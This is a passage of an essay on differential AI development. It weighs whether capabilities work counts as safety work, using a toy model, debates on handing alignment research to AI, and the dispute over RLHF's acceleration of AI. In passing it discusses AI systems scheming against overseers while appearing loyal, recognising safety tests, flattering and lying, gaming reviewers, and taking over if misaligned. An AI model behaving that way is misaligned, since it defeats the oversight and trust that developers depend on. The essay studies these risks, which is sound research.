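The usual standard for such choices is differential progress, which means speeding up safety relative to dangerous capability. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom and describes the idea as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that make people safer. Work that advances both safety and dangerous capability can meet or fail this standard, depending on how much it advances each.

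A simple model makes the condition exact, though it is only an illustration and its units are invented. Let K be the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, and k the capability that researchers add each year. AI then becomes dangerous after K/k years. If researchers also add s units of safety a year, they will have sK/k units by then. With K = 50, k = 10 and s = 4, AI becomes dangerous in five years, when researchers have 20 units of safety.

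Now suppose a project would raise k by a fraction x and s by a fraction y. Safety at the moment of danger becomes

(sK/k) × (1 + y)/(1 + x)

which is an improvement only if y is greater than x. The table shows the results when x is 10%.

| Effect of the project | Years until danger | Safety by then |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Capabilities 10% faster, safety 20% faster | 4.5 | 21.8 |
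| Capabilities 10% faster, safety 5% faster | 4.5 | 19.1 |
| Capabilities 10% faster, safety no faster | 4.5 | 18.2 |

In this example, a project that makes safety research 5% faster leaves the world less prepared, even though it helps every safety researcher and sounds like safety work.

Some safety work takes a certain amount of calendar time whatever tools people have. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, and observing how a system behaves over two years of use takes two years. For such work y is zero, so anything that speeds up capabilities reduces what the work can achieve. In the example, the work loses about five and a half months out of five years.

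Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the world most lacks this slower kind of safety. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, whether or not it obeys them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic virus, so one company's well-behaved model doesn't protect anyone from another person's altered copy. Companies will pay for alignment because it makes their products easier to sell, but hardly anyone makes money from stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. Nielsen thinks the alignment work companies pay for brings dangerous capabilities closer.

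If Nielsen is right, even alignment research can fail the test. But he grants that alignment work reduces some kinds of risk, and people who lost control of their AI systems could not keep building the institutions he wants. His argument is strongest against alignment work that companies would do anyway for their customers.

The model treats safety as a single quantity, but a locked-down data centre can't substitute for an honest AI. Survival may also require a threshold amount of safety. If it takes 30 units, neither 19 nor 22 is enough, and if it takes 15, both are. The model also leaves out the people who die of curable diseases while they wait, and rivals who may respond to one company's progress by spending more, which would make x larger than the company expects.

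It also assumes that safety research always goes at the same speed, which people who want access to frontier models would dispute. Suppose instead that safety researchers add 2 units a year while capability is below 25 and 6 units a year above it, because stronger models let them see the problems that matter. At the original pace, each half takes two and a half years, and the total is again 5 + 15 = 20. If capabilities researchers go 10% faster throughout, the total falls to 18.2, as before, because safety researchers get the better models sooner but have less time with each.

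Hurrying helps only if developers slow down later. If they rush through the first half in two years and then continue at the old pace, the total is 4 + 15 = 19. If they add the half-year they saved to the second half, the total is 4 + 18 = 22. The need for access therefore supports moving quickly through the weak models and slowly near the dangerous ones, which is close to the plan that often came out best in Bostrom's calculations. An engineer who relies on this argument has to expect her company to slow down at that point.

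### Making AI good at safety research first

The best current arguments for acceleration support speeding up only some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, considers a company that has to hand nearly all its safety research and strategy to AI systems, possibly in a rush. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the company should hand over this work when the systems are only slightly above the minimum ability it requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, which means secretly working against the people in charge while appearing loyal. They would still be very useful, because an AI no smarter than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as they do.

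To do this job, the systems would need to run AI experiments, anticipate safety problems, reason well about confusing philosophical questions, and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. Greenblatt and Stastny want these abilities to arrive early relative to more dangerous ones. They would like to avoid speeding up the dangerous ones, but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

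Suppose an AI needs a score of 70 in judgement to do good alignment research. With ordinary training, models might reach 70 only once their skill at hacking and deception has reached 90. If researchers found a way to teach judgement separately, a model might reach 70 while its dangerous skills were still at 75, and a company could use that safer model for the research. Companies may neglect judgement because it is hard to score and programming is easier to sell, so outsiders could make a difference. But the benefit depends on the company stopping training when the dangerous skills reach 75. If it continues until they reach 90, it will have a dangerous model with better judgement about how to achieve its goals.

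Greenblatt and Stastny hope that AIs which start out good enough will improve their own alignment and wisdom, and then those of their successors. They use "tax" for the extra research this takes on top of the research that raises general capability. The tax could be negligible, or ten times the capabilities effort. They guess that the AIs have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks if the first systems are good enough and there is a lead of about a month over rivals.

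That estimate assumes that most of what alignment researchers worry about has been dealt with. The two authors mostly set scheming aside as a problem to solve separately, although they say it accounts for a large part of the difficulty. They also write that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better. Their essay is a plan for a bad situation, so it would be odd to cite it as a reason to get into that situation faster.

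*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (Dai, 2026) proposes speeding up a different ability, strategic competence. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, suggests that an AI with a good enough grasp of strategy might realise that it is too dangerous for AI systems to keep improving themselves, and then help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy. Strategy may be an easier target, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and can start with simpler tasks.

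He prefers this to having AIs refuse to do capabilities research, since a company could easily train them not to refuse. An AI that persuades people openly is harder to object to. But he warns that if the systems are not aligned, being better at strategy would help them take over.

Some of Dai's readers doubted that the problem is a lack of strategy. One wrote that plenty of humans already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" would probably agree. Another reader feared that companies would train their models until the models stopped giving accurate warnings. A more hopeful reader thought that giving every party the same impartial advice might reveal ways to cooperate that none of them had seen. That could matter in a stag hunt, where each side needs a reason to expect restraint from the others, but only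 if rivals trust an adviser that one of them built.

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to governments. Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because it could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Its proposal would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at that ability or at other potentially catastrophic ones, such as engineering pathogens. Governments would subsidise AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought admits that outsiders might be able to retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one. A reader pointed out that it would be hard to define AI that can "meaningfully" do AI research. Most of the subsidised abilities would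 also be useful to someone running a research laboratory.

### The same bottlenecks

In 2026, a critic used that last problem to argue against all proposals of this type. AI systems are bad at alignment research partly because they weigh evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual questions and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The critic argued that the same weaknesses hold them back in capabilities research. If so, fixing these weaknesses would speed up both kinds of research, and y might not be much larger than x.

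A method developed for one purpose can also spread to others. Researchers found that models answered better when told to think step by step. That finding helped inspire the reasoning models that made AI much more capable at mathematics and programming, though it might have seemed a harmless way to get more careful philosophy out of a model. Supporters of selective acceleration sometimes answer that they are unlikely to speed up companies that already spend billions on progress. The critic noticed that the same people say conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies have neglected it, and if so, companies can use those easy gains too.

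The critic also argues that handing alignment research to AI requires trust that is still missing. Even if a company had an AI that could do brilliant alignment research, it would not know whether to believe what the AI told it about the safety of its successor, because today's models can flatter users, lie and ignore their developers' principles. Stronger models are likely to be more skilled anyway, but they may not be more trustworthy. The critic would prefer work on problems such as models recognising safety tests, which seems just as useful for handing over research and less likely to make AI more capable in general.

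Greenblatt and Stastny also want trustworthy systems, so they and the critic disagree mainly about where an extra researcher should go. The critic seems right about that. A skilled AI that nobody can trust is of little use for alignment research, but it can still design a faster training method, because its developers can test whether the method works. The critic argued only that work on conceptual skills takes on unnecessary risk when other projects look equally promising, and did not claim to know that it would do harm.

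*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The systems' results would contain errors that nobody catches, and people might combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

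Some of this would also hold back automated capabilities research. Carlsmith finds that somewhat reassuring in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because companies that want to automate profitable work have a strong incentive to learn how to evaluate it. But he thinks the solutions might come too late, and that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than almost anything else. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that researchers can't use the most direct test, which would be to release a superintelligence and correct the method if it turned out to be misaligned and caused a catastrophe. Rewarding an AI for research that looks good to human reviewers is a poor substitute, because the AI may learn to impress them rather than do good research.

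The case for trying anyway is that people may not be able to keep up otherwise. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says a developer must either extend the range of capability it can handle safely as fast as capability grows, or slow that growth. If huge numbers of AIs are doing capabilities research and only people are working on safety, extending that range fast enough looks hopeless. This is a strong argument for using AI for alignment research once AI is speeding up everything else, but a weaker one for building the automated researcher sooner, because that researcher also starts the acceleration.

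Richard Ngo makes this objection in *What just happened?* (2026). Like Mowshowitz, he thinks an AI built for alignment research would be much the same as one built for capabilities research, and he expects such work to speed up AI's self-improvement much more than its supporters predict. He writes that someone trying to automate alignment research a few years earlier could easily have invented reasoning models along the way. His example is hypothetical, but researchers have made this sort of mistake before.

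### What human feedback did to the race

The best-documented past case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots usable. Paul Christiano led much of the early work on it at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that researchers could not make much headway on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution. Once it existed, they could study how it failed in practice and use its parts to build more ambitious methods such as debate.

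His "wild guess" at the harm was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was at OpenAI, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this far too low. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI, and at least half of ChatGPT's impact was due to RLHF. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once Habryka explained that he meant 2–5% of a very broad total. But Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, while Habryka thought the extra investment had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. By Habryka's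 figures, RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano put his own contribution at a few days.

The technical evidence is mixed. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a small model trained with RLHF to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. This counts against Christiano only if developers had already trained the larger model on good example answers, as Ngo says they had. Ngo also points to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic early Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF. But another participant in the 2023 discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

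Arguments about alignment also helped to justify larger models. According to Ngo, safety researchers at OpenAI struggled to get small language models to obey instructions and concluded that they needed stronger ones. Amodei then led the work on GPT-3, partly on the grounds that a more capable model would help alignment research. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, presented a project that let a model search the web as a way to make it more honest, and much of the project's code ended up in ChatGPT. Ngo is well informed because he was at OpenAI for part of this period, but he also has regrets and says he too was slow to question its leaders.

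One critic told Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and that one has to weigh the harms against the benefits. This is a good answer, but the timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers had an extra year to build on it, but chatbots also arrived a year earlier. A commenter on Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the good effects.

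The benefits also came more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He acknowledged this is a serious argument against the value of the early work, because people could have waited until somebody else developed RLHF. Ngo says the more advanced methods RLHF was supposed to lead to mostly never arrived, though Anthropic says later safety methods have built on it.

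Christiano also defended RLHF on grounds of timing. He argued that if researchers avoid it, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be slower now but faster and more abrupt once they recognise what AI can do. This unused potential is called an overhang. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion spending could still jump tenfold. In terms of the model, he was recommending faster progress through the early stretch in exchange for slower progress through the late one.

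Ngo objects that the period of slower progress never comes. Safety-minded people have cited overhangs to defend faster algorithmic progress, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Altman told OpenAI staff that faster algorithmic progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power, even though the argument depended on that supply being limited. Ngo compares people who reason this way to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

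The dispute does not settle whether RLHF did more harm than good, and Ngo himself says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world. But if Habryka is right, much of the acceleration came from the investors and rivals that a popular product attracted. A researcher who asks only whether a method makes models smarter will miss that effect when estimating x.

### A test for one researcher

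Someone who says that her capabilities work is really safety work should be able to name the capability, and "better reasoning" is too broad. A pretraining engineer who lowers the loss improves almost everything a model does, so her work can hardly help safety more than it helps capabilities unless safety researchers benefit more than everyone else. Someone who trains a model to find mistakes in safety assessments can at least name the task that will go faster, and then ask what else the same training would improve. The engineer may have other reasons to keep her job, such as the cures AI might bring, but she should stop claiming that it is safety work.

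She also needs to know who else is working on the problem. If 200 people at Google and OpenAI already are, her work will probably do little good or harm. A neglected problem gives her more influence, but perhaps only until companies see that her solution is profitable. Ngo advises people to assume that they are choosing for many others too, because colleagues copy one another and reason alike. A project that seems harmless when one careful person does it may no longer seem so if 500 people use the same excuse.

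Much depends on who gets the result. If she publishes it, every developer can use it. If she keeps it inside one company, she has to ask whether that company would use a better AI researcher to check its models or to build the next one sooner. She can also tell no one. A researcher at an alignment group recalled that in early 2023 its members discussed why language models were poor at acting on their own and how to fix this. They didn't publish these ideas because they saw them as easy ways to advance capabilities. The researcher added that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that the group had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Anyone who wants recognition will therefore be tempted to decide that publishing is safe.

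A rule against asking certain questions has drawbacks too. The head of the Anthropic team that studies how people can supervise stronger AI replied to Ngo that such restrictions seem contrary to real scientific progress. A researcher can take this objection seriously and still decide case by case whom to tell about an answer.

Finally, the engineer should write down what would change her mind, preferably where others can read it. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. She might decide, for example, to leave pretraining if no safety team has used her work within 18 months, or if her company reaches the frontier and then speeds up. When Coxon joined OpenAI, he assumed that governments would step in if necessary. If he had written down what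 he expected them to have done by 2025, he could have checked that year whether they had done it.
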